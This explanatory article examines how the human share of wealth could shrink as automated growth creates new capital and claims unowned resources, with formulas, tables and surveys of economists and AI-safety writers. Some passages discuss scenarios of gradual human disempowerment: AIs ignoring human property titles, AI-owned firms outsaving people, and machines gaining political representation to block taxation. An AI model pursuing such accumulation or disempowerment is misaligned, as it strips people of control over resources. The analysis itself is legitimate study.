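# Unowned resources and the human share of wealth in an AI economy

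## What the question asks and what it takes for granted

The human share of wealth is the fraction of all private and public wealth that humans own, directly or through firms, funds and states. Today it is close to 100%. Since at least 2014, economists and writers on artificial intelligence have asked whether it would stay that high if machines did most or all of the world's work. It could fall through theft or conquest. But growth also creates wealth that nobody owned before, including new machines, firms and energy supplies and, further off, the matter and sunlight of space. If most of this new wealth went to non-human owners, the human share would shrink even if every person kept everything they had.

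Suppose people own all the wealth in the economy, worth 100 units. They keep all of it, and its value stays the same. Total wealth then doubles ten times, and all the growth belongs to others. Ten doublings multiply the total by 1,024, to 102,400 units, of which people still hold 100. Nobody is poorer than at the start, but people's share has fallen from 100% to just under 0.1%. It fell to 50% with the first doubling and was below 1% by the seventh.

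The example makes two extreme assumptions. People have a *fixed endowment*, meaning holdings whose real value stays constant, either because the owners consume the returns or because there are none, and they get no part of anything new. If people had reinvested their returns and their holdings had grown as fast as the whole economy, their share would have stayed the same. Fast growth alone therefore does not dilute anyone's share. Once others own something, the change in people's share depends on the *growth gap*, which is the growth rate of everyone else's wealth minus the growth rate of human wealth, in percentage points a year.

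### Capital, wages and full automation

*Wealth* here means the value of everything that someone holds title to, minus what they owe. *Capital* is narrower. The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel started much of the recent argument with their essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, which uses "capital" to mean everything productive besides labour, such as the chair and scissors in a barber shop. *Labour income* is what people earn by working, and *capital income* is what they earn by owning: profit, interest and rent. In developed countries the capital share of income has moved between 20 and 40 percent, so most income has gone to labour.

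Wages have held up because capital needs workers to use it. A third hammer adds little for a worker with two hands, so as owners accumulate hammers, each hammer earns less and each worker becomes more valuable. Trammell and Patel take this to be the standard view among economists, and they think it explains why accumulation by the rich has tended to correct itself. The correction would end under *full automation*, the state in which machines can do all productive work, so that human labour no longer limits output. An additional robot would then need no additional worker, robots would stay useful as they multiplied, and their owners' share of all income would approach 100%.

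In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo reaches the same end point with a formal model. He separates bottleneck work, which growth requires, from supplementary work, which it does not. In his model, the economy automates all bottleneck work as computing power expands, though people may keep some supplementary work. Output then grows because computing power grows, and labour's share of output converges to zero.

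Wages can stay above zero even as labor's share of GDP falls toward zero. In Restrepo's model, the wage settles at the cost of the computing power that could do the same job. Fortune's (2026) account of the paper explains that people may still earn something, but their wages no longer rise with GDP. Wages also need not fall steadily. In an older growth model, Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* found that machines raise human wages at first, when they do only a few jobs, and that wages can fall later, once computers do most jobs.

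Wages are also how people who own nothing come to own something. Without them, a person gets part of the growing total by already holding assets or by receiving a transfer from someone who does. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made this point in *Three impacts of machine intelligence* in August 2014. In his optimistic case, new value reaches humans mainly because they own some of the machines.

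Trammell and Patel report that about 25% of Americans have no wealth or negative wealth, and that 42% held no stocks as of 2022. Among the poorest half, about half of wealth is real estate, typically a home. A cheap house isn't used to make computers, robots or energy, so its owner has little reason to expect its value to grow with an automated economy.

### Two outcomes that are often confused

Much of the writing on this subject is about inequality among people. It deals with a scenario in which AIs are property, like looms or trucks, and humans own all of them, so the human share of wealth stays at 100% however unequally people divide it. Trammell and Patel argue that without heavy redistribution, approximately everything would eventually belong to those who were richest at the transition, or to their heirs, and among these to the ones who save most and invest for the long run. They measure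 inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when everyone has the same to 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. They would not be surprised by an income figure of around 0.95 after full automation. The highest that any country has recorded is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

The other scenario has owners who are not people. Its clearest statement is by the blogger Beren. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) assumes that peace holds and that humanity starts out owning all the capital. The human share still shrinks towards zero, because independent AI agents keep part of the value they create, invest it, and build up capital of their own. The owners could also be investment funds and corporations that nobody controls but themselves, as *Ascended Economy?* (2016), an essay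 on the blog Slate Star Codex, imagined. Christiano's example was PepsiCo holding 30% of the world's resources and pursuing a corporate mission that interests no human. He thought this would be surprising, though not unthinkable.

Telling these apart requires a second measure, the *typical person's share*, which is the fraction of all wealth that a person of median wealth holds. For example, in a world of ten people with 100 units of wealth between them, nine have 5 units each and the tenth has 55, so the typical person's share starts at 5%. Total wealth then doubles ten times.

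| Who receives the growth | Human share afterwards | Typical person's share afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, in proportion to what they had | 100% | 5% |
| The richest person only | 100% | 0.005% |
| AI-owned firms only | 0.1% | 0.005% |

The median person's outcome is the same in the last two rows, so figures about typical households cannot show whether the wealth went to a few people or to no people at all. The human share does not measure how concentrated wealth is among people. The typical person's share of all wealth equals the human share multiplied by the median person's fraction of human wealth. Either factor can collapse while the other stays steady, or both can collapse together.

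Many misunderstandings come from confusing what the question asks with what it takes for granted. In *Dos Capital*, published in January 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists the unstated premises of Trammell and Patel's essay. One is that humans remain the main holders of capital. He grants that extreme inequality among people follows from the full list of premises, but objects that if AIs may own capital, the best returns would go to them, and which humans are rich would matter much less.

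Both measures count legal ownership and ignore control. A firm owned by pension funds counts as human wealth even if AI managers make all its decisions. Beren expects owners to have little practical say long before they lose their majority. Christiano instead counts resources by the values they serve, regardless of who owns them. That is arguably closer to what people care about, but legal ownership is far easier to measure.

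### The assumption of respected property

All the estimates that follow assume that nobody, human or machine, will seize or swindle away what people already own. Many dispute this. Three well-known figures in AI safety rejected it in the debate of January 2026, in remarks that Zvi collected. Eliezer Yudkowsky saw no reason why a superintelligence would care about human legal titles, Oliver Habryka pointed out that ownership has not historically survived changes of this size, and Jan Kulveit mocked the belief that private property would stay "sacred and human". Simon Lermen's *On Owning Galaxies*, from the same month, adds that property always depends on somebody's power to defend it, and that humans would no longer have that power.

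Some people think the assumption could hold. Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, compares humans who live off their assets to the people of Alaska, whom the other forty-nine states could easily overpower but do not rob. He thinks they refrain mainly because taking everything Alaskans own would destroy everyone's trust in property. AIs with assets would have the same reason to leave human owners alone, since any of them might be next. He concedes that this argument fails if a single AI rapidly outgrows everyone else, or if AIs can coordinate so well that they no longer need property rules.

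The assumption is worth granting even if Assadi is wrong, because theft and dilution are separate ways to lose a share, and we can see how large one is only by excluding the other. If the human share stayed high under perfect respect for property, defending existing titles would be enough to preserve it. Patel comes close to this view in *Give AIs a stake in the future*, arguing that once AIs outcompete people economically, humanity's entire stake depends on the survival of present laws, contracts and property rights. If the share fell to a thousandth anyway, the survival of those laws would be necessary but far from sufficient. An estimate made on this assumption is also roughly an upper bound, since adding theft from humans to the same scenario could only lower it.

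The protection covers ownership but not value, so the owner of a house keeps the house however its value changes relative to everything else. It also covers only what somebody already owns, which leaves out two large categories.

*Newly built capital* is the machines, data centres, factories, software and firms created after an estimate's starting date. If existing owners have no stake in it, their share of wealth falls by *dilution*, even if their own firms do well. An *unowned resource* is something useful that no one yet holds title to, such as most matter and sunlight beyond Earth. Under a rule of *first possession*, it belongs to whoever first takes or uses it. An AI-run company that was the first to reach and mine an asteroid would take nothing from any human owner under that rule.

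### Who raised the question

People with rather different worries have raised this question several times. In *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation*, Christiano (2014) argued that the distribution of resources soon after the arrival of human-level AI might last for a very long time. He worried most that influence might shift to machines with alien values during the transition. He called the argument plausible "though very far from certain".

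Ten years later Beren restated the concern in terms of capital and new entrants, with Europe's landed aristocracy as the precedent. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* used the same analogy to describe a peaceful transition that its readers might accept, in which AIs steal nothing and humans no longer monopolise control. In a parallel discussion of inequality, *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* sets out the argument that if everyone has equally good AI investment advice, everyone earns the same return and today's ranking by wealth stays the same.

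The two lines met around the turn of 2026, when Trammell and Patel's essay drew replies from both economists and AI-safety writers. Assadi took up the ownership side in his essay and then in an interview on the podcast AXRP. The host, Daniel Filan, summed up the world under discussion as one where, by 2100 or so, AIs do basically all the work and humans own some land or some corporations and live off the proceeds (AXRP's *48* (2026)). He did not specify how much land or what fraction of the corporations. In February, Kulveit's *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* described most economic modelling of the post-AGI period as irrelevant or actively misleading, because it changes a few parameters and keeps the structure of today's economy. This is a fair reason to be cautious about any number such modelling produces.

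### What an estimate needs

Three quantities determine the human share of wealth at a later date. The first is the growth of total wealth. The second is the growth of human holdings, which are people's present assets plus the returns they reinvest rather than consume. The third is the human part of new claims, meaning the fraction of new firms and newly claimed resources, beyond that reinvestment, in which people get a stake.

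The opening example sets the second and third to zero, and changing them one at a time shows how differently they affect the human share. If human holdings double five times while total wealth doubles ten times, and people still receive no part of new claims, they end with 3,200 units out of 102,400, or about 3%. If the endowment instead stays fixed and people receive a tenth of all new wealth, they end with 10,330 units, or about 10%. With half of all new wealth, they end with about 50%. In these last two cases, the original 100 units, though legally protected, add only about a tenth of a percentage point, so people's share of total wealth nearly equals their share of new wealth.

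## Calculating how fast a share of wealth falls

Elementary algebra gives the future human share of wealth from the growth of total wealth, the growth of human holdings and the human fraction of new claims. One formula covers holdings that stay constant, another covers holdings that grow at a different rate from everyone else's, and a third covers resources that get their first owners. The results are only as accurate as the growth rates and fractions used, but the algebra alone is enough to settle some arguments.

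### Holdings that stand still

The share of a fixed endowment changes only because total wealth changes. Write s₀ for the starting share and n for the number of times total wealth has doubled since. The share is then

sₙ = s₀ ÷ 2ⁿ

The share halves with each doubling. Owners who start with everything fall below 1% at the seventh doubling, as in the opening example. They hold about a millionth after twenty doublings and slightly less than a billionth after thirty. Each tenfold fall takes about three and a third doublings, however small the share already is.

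How many years a given fall in the share takes depends only on how long wealth takes to double. At 3% annual growth, wealth doubles roughly every 23 years, so seven doublings take about 160 years. If wealth doubled every year, they would take seven years.

Few owners fit the formula exactly. Most people who own shares or savings reinvest some of the return and do better than it predicts. Owners of buildings and machines may do worse, because these assets wear out.

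### Holdings that grow at a different rate

Suppose human wealth grows at rate h and everyone else's wealth at rate p. Both are continuous rates, meaning that growth compounds at every moment instead of once a year. The difference hardly matters when growth is slow, but wealth that doubles every year has a continuous rate of 69%, not 100%.

It is easiest to work with *odds*, meaning human wealth divided by everyone else's. A human share of 90% is odds of 9 to 1, and a share of 1% is odds of 1 to 99. For a share s, the odds are s/(1−s). After t years, human wealth has grown by the factor exp(ht) and other wealth by exp(pt). Dividing one by the other gives

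s/(1−s) = s₀/(1−s₀) × exp(−(p−h)t)

The odds shrink by a constant percentage each year. That percentage depends only on the growth gap p−h, because growth common to both sides cancels out.

For a fall from 90% to 1%, the odds have to shrink by a factor of 9 × 99, or 891. The natural logarithm of 891 is 6.79, so the time in years is 6.79 divided by the gap. A gap of 2 points, or 0.02, gives 340 years.

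| Growth gap | Years from 90% to 50% | Years from 90% to 10% | Years from 90% to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 110 | 220 | 340 |
| 3 points | 73 | 146 | 226 |
| 30 points | 7 | 15 | 23 |
| 69 points (others' wealth doubles yearly, human wealth stands still) | 3 | 6 | 10 |

The human share falls slowly near 100%, quickly through the middle and slowly again near zero. Even a fall from 99% to 98% halves the odds, just as a fall from 2% to 1% does. A human share that is still close to 100% is therefore weak evidence that the odds aren't falling.

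How fast the human share of wealth falls depends on the gap between the growth rates of human wealth and others' wealth, though a common error is to judge it by how fast the economy grows. If others' wealth grows at 50% a year and human wealth at 49%, the gap is 1 point, and the human share takes about 680 years to fall from 90% to 1%. If others' wealth grows at only 3% a year and human wealth doesn't grow at all, the gap is 3 points, and the same fall takes 226 years.

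The first of these economies could not last 680 years. Others' wealth would double about 490 times, growing by a factor larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Very fast growth has to end after a limited number of doublings, and over such a boom the ratio of the two growth rates is more informative than the gap between them. If others' wealth doubles m times, the odds shrink by a factor of 2 to the power m(1−h/p). Over a boom of thirty doublings, humans who start with a 90% share end with 86% if their wealth grows at 98% of the others' rate, and with less than 0.03% if it grows at half the others' rate.

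Owners who reinvest at market returns lose share slowly even when growth is very fast, and might lose little before the growth ends, but owners who lag by a large fraction of the growth rate lose nearly all of their share.

### Resources that get their first owners

Growth rates are an awkward way to describe a large unowned resource passing into ownership. Let U be the value of the newly owned resources as a multiple of all existing wealth, and let a be the fraction that humans get. Humans held s out of 1 before. Afterwards they hold s + aU out of 1 + U, so their new share is

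(s + aU) ÷ (1 + U)

The new human share can also be written as a + (s−a)/(1+U), which shows that it moves from s toward a as U grows. Suppose humans own 90% of everything and get a tenth of the new resources. If those are worth as much as all existing wealth, the human share falls to 50%. If they are worth 99 times as much, it falls to 10.8%, and beyond that point the wealth humans already held has little effect on their share.

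When a is zero, the formula reduces to the one for a fixed endowment. When a is greater than s, the human share rises, so a large enough allotment could also reverse an earlier fall.

The allotment formula can show how the human share first falls below 100%, which the growth formula cannot. At exactly 100% the odds are infinite, and no growth gap can reduce them, because others have no wealth to grow. An allotment can give them some. If it were as large as existing wealth and humans got 80% of it, the human share would fall from 100% to 90%, and the table applies from there.

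U is a ratio of values, so we cannot calculate it from tonnes of rock or watts of sunlight alone, because a material that becomes a million times more plentiful also becomes cheaper. How large U could be in space depends on which resources anyone can reach and use, and how soon.

### How spending creates a gap

An owner's wealth grows at the rate of return minus the fraction of wealth that the owner spends or pays in tax each year. If two owners earn the same rate of return and pay the same fraction in tax, their growth rates differ by the difference between the fractions they spend.

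Trammell and Patel say that for inequality to stabilize after full automation, everyone would have to face the same tax rate, suffer no shocks to their wealth, save at the same rate and earn the same interest. These are also the conditions for a growth gap of zero, whether the owners are people or machines. Returns may well differ, because some of the best investments are open only to some owners, but differences in saving alone are enough to produce a gap.

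How people decide what to spend matters more as returns rise. If a household spends 4% of its wealth each year, its wealth grows 4 percentage points more slowly than that of an AI-owned firm that spends nothing on its own enjoyment, whether returns are 5% or 50%. If the household instead spends 80% of its income, the gap is still 4 points when returns are 5%, but it is 40 points when returns are 50%. The human share of wealth takes 170 years to fall from 90% to 1% with a 4-point gap, and 17 years with a 40-point gap. American foundations generally have to spend at least 5% of their assets each year. Trammell and Patel think this minimum would become close to meaningless, since they expect interest rates in a fully automated world to be many times higher.

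Christiano's *Machine intelligence and capital* describes where such differences would lead. In his model, whoever controls resources today also controls what those resources produce tomorrow. The model tracks values rather than persons, so a resource counts towards whatever it is being used for. Under some values it is best to invest everything, and under others it is best to spend part now. The share used for values that favour spending falls until the great majority of resources serve extremely patient values, and then the distribution stops changing. Someone who received 1% of the world's resources and invested it all could still hold 1% a very long time later.

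Christiano calls this model naive and empirically untenable, because patient investors plainly don't own the world. His main explanation is that people are the most important resource, and nobody can own the next generation. An investor with 1% of all capital collects only about 0.3% of world output, since most output goes to wages. Governments also tax the returns, and investors die, and their heirs and managers want somewhat different things.

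He expects machine intelligence to weaken each of these obstacles. An investor with 1% of resources would own about 1% of the machines that do the work, and would collect about 1% of what used to be wages. The investor could also appoint a machine manager that shares the investor's aims exactly and never dies. His argument about tax is weaker because it relies on machines winning political representation and using it to block redistribution. A government that still answered to people could go on taxing capital.

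Christiano also considers windfalls, which are gains that go to whoever is in the right place. He argues that an investor with x% of all resources can own x% of the agents who look for windfalls. In the allotment formula, this means assuming that a equals s, so even an enormous U leaves every share unchanged. The assumption is reasonable if claiming takes only capital and everyone has equal access to it. It fails if the rules or a head start favour some claimants.

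### What economists have proved about patience

Economists had a similar theorem well before anyone applied it to machines. Frank Ramsey guessed in 1928 that society would divide into "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level". Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, confirmed the guess for an economy in a steady state. His model has a fixed number of households that live forever, earn wages and cannot borrow, and one of them is more patient than all the others.

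In this model, the return on capital falls as capital accumulates. The most patient household keeps saving until the return, after depreciation, falls to the lowest rate at which it still finds saving worthwhile. At that rate every other household prefers to spend, so the most patient household ends up owning all the capital and the others live on their wages.

It is harder to determine whether an economy would ever reach this state. *On Ramsey's conjecture* (Mitra and Sorger, 2013) reviews three decades of work on models in which households make decisions at separate dates, such as once a year. Those economies can cycle forever, and in one example even the most patient household repeatedly runs out of capital. Mitra and Sorger then prove that if time runs continuously, the most patient household owns all the capital from some finite date onwards, whatever each household started with. The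 theorem does not give the date, which could be centuries away.

Two features of the model fit an automated economy badly. The impatient households rely on wages, which full automation could shrink to a tiny part of income. Even with wages, if households can borrow, everyone but the most patient eventually consumes nothing, according to a 1982 result by Bewley that Mitra and Sorger cite. The model also needs returns to fall as capital accumulates, and under full automation they might not. Different degrees of patience would then produce different growth rates, and the formula for the growth gap would apply directly.

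### Beliefs and betting

Blume and Easley (2006) showed in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* that only discount factors and beliefs determine who survives in *complete* markets, where people can trade claims on every possible future event. A person survives if their consumption does not dwindle to zero. A discount factor measures patience, so someone with a factor of 0.97 values a unit of benefit next year at 97% of a unit now.

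Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, combine the two traits into a *survival index*, which is the logarithm of the person's discount factor minus a measure of how far their beliefs are from the truth. In a complete market where total resources stay within fixed bounds, anyone whose index is below the highest vanishes.

This puts impatience and error on the same scale. If a trader believes that a fair coin lands heads 60% of the time and bets all their savings, 60% on heads and 40% on tails, their wealth falls on average by about 2% per toss relative to that of an equally patient trader with correct beliefs. A trader with correct beliefs and a discount factor of 0.97 falls behind one with a factor of 0.99 at the same rate per period. The mistaken trader's share of wealth would take well over three centuries to fall from 90% to 1% with one toss a year, but a little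 over six years with one toss a week. If AI investors had even slightly more accurate beliefs than human investors, frequent trading could make their wealth grow much faster.

This result depends on its assumptions and can reverse if some risks have no market. Blume and Easley describe cases in which irrational optimists bid up the price of assets, better-informed people respond by saving less, and the better-informed people's share of wealth falls toward zero.

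Fast growth can also overturn the result, which matters more here. Once total resources grow without limit, survival depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as a person consumes more. Suppose that doubling Ann's consumption cuts the value of a further unit to a quarter, while doubling Bob's only halves it. Ann has a discount factor of 0.99 and Bob 0.97, and both have correct beliefs. Ann ends up with everything if the economy does not grow, but on Blume and Easley's formula for growing economies, Bob does if growth is faster than about 2% a year. Ann expects to be rich later, so she sees little point in saving, whereas Bob still wants more. In an AI boom, then, the winners would be the owners who kept wanting more wealth, and AI firms that exist to expand might fit that description better than most people do.

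Trammell and Patel analyse risk using the *Kelly rule*, under which you invest to maximise the expected logarithm of your wealth. If you bet repeatedly at even odds and have a 60% chance of winning each time, the rule is to stake 20% of your wealth on each bet. Your wealth then grows by about 2% per bet over the long run. If you stake 10%, it grows by about 1.5%. If you stake 40%, you earn more on average across all possible outcomes, but your wealth almost certainly shrinks over time because each loss leaves you with too little to bet.

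Their claim is about the very long run. If everyone saves at the same rate and has the same investment opportunities, and at least some people invest in roughly this way, then the probability that these people own 99% of the world, or any other fraction short of all of it, approaches one as time passes. Trammell and Patel say that the rule is optimal only for growing wealth, and a sensible person might want to take less risk.

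Related work by Evstigneev, Hens and Schenk-Hoppé is somewhat reassuring for human owners. They studied investors who divide their money among assets in fixed proportions and consume part of the dividends. Only one rule, similar to the Kelly rule, lets an investor keep a positive share of market wealth from any starting point. On these assumptions, cleverer rivals could not reduce the share of a person who followed this rule to zero, as long as that person saved as much as the rivals did.

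### One patient person is not humanity

The theorems describe single investors, so they need care when applied to humanity as a whole. Suppose humans own 90 units of wealth out of 100 and AIs own the other 10. The owners of 80 of the human units spend enough to have a growth gap of 3 points, while the owners of the remaining 10 reinvest everything and grow their wealth as fast as the AI owners do. The gap for human wealth as a whole starts a little below 3 points, and putting 3 points into the formula gives a human share of 1% after 226 years. The actual share would be about 50%, because the spenders would have almost nothing by then, while the humans who reinvested everything would still own as much as the AIs.

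The overall gap closes by itself as thrifty owners come to hold more of human wealth. A long-run estimate of the human share therefore depends more on whether some people save as much as the most patient AIs, and on how much those people own at the start, than on how much the average person saves. A few dynasties or trusts could sustain the human share for a long time, but the typical person's share would fall roughly as fast as it would without them.

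### Land and other things in fixed supply

Unlike a fixed endowment, a plot of land can change in value even though its area stays constant. As everyone else grows richer, they may bid more for the same plot. If land prices rise as fast as total wealth, a landowner who spends all the rent and buys no more assets still keeps the same share of wealth. The results about saving would apply only partly to landowners, because their wealth grows through rising land prices rather than reinvestment.

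How much protection this gives depends on the share of total income that natural resources earn. Eden and Kuruc (2024), in *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size*, put it at less than 5% of world income, and at about 3% in 2019. They count underground energy and minerals, timber, cropland and pasture. The share has shown no trend in half a century, even though capital and labour grew much faster than the use of any natural resource they examined.

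Suppose the fraction stayed at 5% under full automation, and humans owned all of these resources and nothing else. They would hold roughly 5% of all wealth, however large the total became. If the value of their holdings stayed constant instead, ten doublings of total wealth would reduce their share to 0.005%.

The fraction may not stay at 5%. Eden and Kuruc give a formula for how it changes, which again uses odds, in this case the income of natural resources divided by all other income. As capital and labour become more plentiful relative to resources, these odds change by the factor (E/G)ᶜ, where E is the quantity of natural resources and G is the combined quantity of capital and labour. The exponent c describes how well natural resources and the combination of capital and labour can replace each other. The following table starts from 5% and doubles G ten times while holding E constant.

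| Can capital replace natural resources? | Exponent c | Resources' part of all income afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| With difficulty | −0.5 | 63% |
| A little less easily than in the neutral case | −0.1 | 9.5% |
| Neutral case | 0 | 5% |
| Easily | 0.5 | 0.16% |

The flat trend of the past fifty years points to an exponent near zero. But Eden and Kuruc assume that future populations stay close to historical experience, and an automated economy with a thousand times as much capital would be far outside it. Trammell and Patel presume that the fraction would eventually rise to 100%, as solar panels and robot factories fill the world, but think it may stay low for a long time first. If they are right, owners of land and minerals could seem to miss out on the early growth, then regain a large share late in the process. That also requires the supply of land and minerals to stay fixed. If resources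 from space became good substitutes for those on Earth, an acre on Earth would be a smaller part of the supply, and its price might never catch up.

Homeowners get little of this protection. Trammell and Patel calculate that the price of the median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Most of the house's price goes toward a building that wears out or, in a city, toward closeness to other people. Eden and Kuruc leave urban land out of their count. Including it would make the fraction much higher, but there is little reason to think that machines would pay for closeness to people.

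### Income shares are not wealth shares

The 5% above is a share of income, not wealth. The two shares differ today because wages count as income, but nobody owns workers as assets. Suppose wages are 60% of all income and natural resources earn 5%. Owners then collect the other 40%, an eighth of which comes from natural resources. If investors pay the same price for a dollar of income from any asset, natural resources make up about 12.5% of wealth. The two shares would be equal only if wages fell to zero.

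The same mistake can hide a collapse in human ownership. Suppose humans own just 10% of all assets but still earn all the wages, which are 60% of income. They receive 64% of all income, so anyone looking only at income would think they were doing fine. If machines then took over the remaining work, the human share of income would fall to 10% without any change in who owned what.

Most growth forecasts concern output, which is a kind of income, so they need similar care. An asset that pays 4 units a year forever is worth 100 when investors demand a 4% return. If automation triples the payment to 12 but raises the required return to 15%, the asset's value falls to 80. Trammell and Patel similarly write that an index fund's dividends would rise under automation while stock prices might fall. Total wealth can therefore grow much more slowly than output while returns are rising, so a forecast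 that output will double ten times does not by itself mean that a fixed endowment's share of wealth will halve ten times.

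## Estimating how fast total wealth would grow

The share formulas require a growth rate, and forecasts of that rate range from about 3% a year, roughly the world economy's present pace, to a doubling every year. Most of the disagreement is about whether machines will ever do all the work. If they do, even ordinary economic models produce very fast growth.

### Machines that build machines

Under full automation, an extra machine no longer needs an extra worker, because the owner can buy another machine to operate it. Doubling the number of machines, including robots and computers, therefore doubles output. Some of that output is more machines, which produce more output in turn, so the economy can grow only as fast as machines can make more machines.

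In the simplest model, yearly output Y is proportional to capital K:

Y = aK

If owners reinvest a fraction i of output and a fraction d of the machines wears out each year, capital grows at the rate

g = ia − d

Suppose 100 units of machines produce 50 units of output in a year. Their owners consume half and turn the other 25 into new machines, while 5 units of old machines wear out. The next year starts with 120 units, so growth is 20%. Growth stays at 20% because each unit still produces as much as before, and the economy doubles in a little under four years. If the owners consumed nothing, it would grow by 45% a year and double in less than two years.

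The most careful attempt to put real numbers into this model is Damon Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from every other. He adds data on the equipment each industry needs and how fast it wears out. He then calculates which mix of industries could expand fastest if all output went back into production, using a method devised by John von Neumann. He assumes full automation but no other new technology.

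His series *The AI Industrial Explosion* adds the obstacles one at a time. These are the results for factories that run around the clock with normal stops for maintenance:

| What the calculation includes | Growth rate (continuous, per year) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour, everything reinvested | 85% | 0.8 years |
| Plus the cost of robots and computers | 79% | 0.9 years |
| Plus costlier mining and a switch away from fossil fuels | 70% | 1.0 year |
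| Plus delays in building and delivery | 59% | 1.2 years |
| Plus consumption by the owners | 32% | 2.2 years |

The cost of robots has surprisingly little effect on the doubling time. Binder assumes that a robot costs $30,000 to build and replaces labour that costs $30 an hour, around the clock, so it pays for itself in about six weeks. If robots and computing both cost ten times as much as he assumes, the doubling time rises from 0.9 years to 1.5.

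Consumption makes the largest difference, and it also affects who ends up owning the machines. In the last row, owners consume a little under half of what they could reinvest. If people consumed that much while AI-owned firms reinvested everything at the same return, the firms' wealth would grow 27 percentage points a year faster, and the human share would fall from 90% to 1% in about 25 years.

Binder's figures describe physical output. He does not try to convert them into GDP, because machine-made goods would become much cheaper. Doubling the number of machines would not double wealth if each machine lost value relative to land or other things people own. Trammell made a related point to the research organisation Epoch AI, saying that real GDP is not a quantity and that new goods can invalidate conclusions that treat it as one. A yearly doubling of machines is therefore better evidence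 about industrial capacity than about total wealth.

### When growth itself accelerates

In the simple model, economies grow exponentially, at a constant rate, so those with equal rates keep their relative sizes. If the growth rate instead rises with the size of the economy, larger economies grow faster than smaller ones.

New ideas could make the growth rate rise. Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?* gives the standard explanation. Doubling the machines and workers should double output, since you could build a copy of every factory. But it also doubles the resources available for research, and everyone can use a new idea without using it up, so output more than doubles.

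Growth may have accelerated like this before. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, cites estimates that world output first grew faster than 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, faster than 0.3% around 1400 and faster than 3% shortly after 1900. He attributes the acceleration to a feedback loop in which more ideas produced more output, which fed more people, who had more ideas. Around 1880, people in richer countries began having fewer children as their incomes rose, which broke the loop. Since then, output per person in the leading economies has grown steadily at about 2% a year. AI systems that could do research would restore the loop, because extra output could buy extra researchers again. The ancient figures are rough, though, and the data for the steady trend of the last 150 years are much better.

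The usual threshold for *explosive growth* also comes from Davidson's report. He defined it as growth in world output of more than 30% a year, about ten times the present rate. At 30%, output doubles in about 2.6 years. His colleague Ajeya Cotra had already used growth of 20–30% a year to define transformative AI. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) kept Davidson's threshold and added that output must exceed its highest previous level by 30%, so that a rebound from a disaster does not count.

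Erdil and Besiroglu show that growth can accelerate under full automation even if output rises less than proportionally with capital. Suppose that 1% more capital raises output by β%, and that 1% more research effort eventually raises productivity by 0.32%, a figure they take from US data. Growth accelerates if β and 0.32 add up to more than 1, so β must exceed 0.68. Copying every factory would double output, which corresponds to a β of 1.

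They also reach the threshold in a second model, which assumes no new ideas. In this model, the hardware for an AI that does one worker's job costs $15,000, based on a rough estimate of the human brain's computing power and the price of chips. The economy then grows by more than 30% a year if it saves at least 20% of its output, as many Western countries have done. If it saved 10%, the hardware would have to cost less than about $5,600 for growth that fast. Both the estimate of the brain's computing power and the assumption that AI software would match the brain's efficiency are very uncertain.

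### Could one country outgrow the rest?

Davidson followed the consequences for nations in August 2025, in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He uses a curve on which an economy's growth rate is proportional to its output:

Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t)

If two countries have outputs of 2 and 1, and k is 0.01, the larger starts by growing at 2% a year and the smaller at 1%. After 40 years their outputs are 10 and 1.7. After 49 years they are 100 and just under 2, and half a year later the larger country produces 99% of the total without having taken anything from the smaller one. The larger country's curve reaches infinity in year 50, which no real economy could do, so it can only describe the approach to some physical limit.

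Davidson discusses several conditions that the argument needs. The curve treats each country as a closed economy. If countries trade, a bigger trading bloc grows faster, so a leader with a quarter of world output would grow more slowly than the other three quarters trading together. The leader would have to start with more than half. The United States has about 25% today. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Davidson calculates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

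The leader would also have to manage without its suppliers. No country can make advanced chips alone, and Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut everyone's output to a third. He thinks a country might still accept this loss, or threaten it to bargain for a favourable deal, if its economy could recover within a year or two.

Davidson considers the spread of technology a more serious obstacle. The leader has to make discoveries that other countries can then copy, as Japan and China did when they grew faster than the United States. To stop this, the leader would have to prevent its own firms from selling AI services, robots and chips abroad. Most of the world's factories are also outside the United States, so American AI firms would have good reason to help build the new machines there. Davidson concludes that a country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a large and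 well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. He is unsure whether any country would make that effort.

If people owned the leading country's wealth, the human share would stay at 100%, but the typical person's share would collapse because most people live elsewhere. The same arithmetic would apply to AI-owned firms that traded mainly with one another, produced more than half of world output and kept their technology to themselves. If those firms instead sold to everyone and human investors could buy their shares, all owners would benefit from the acceleration, and it would not dilute anyone's share of wealth.

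Davidson also considers a single company with a temporary monopoly on the best AI that acquires $1 trillion of machines, which then double every month. After nine months it would have $512 trillion, more than the roughly $400 trillion of productive capital in the rest of the world. He first thought this unlikely because he expected machines to double about once a year at the start. He later called it more plausible if a burst of progress in AI software came before the industrial growth.

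### What the evidence showed in 2026

None of this acceleration is visible in economic statistics. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) write that AI's measured contribution to GDP is small relative to what the systems can do. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years.

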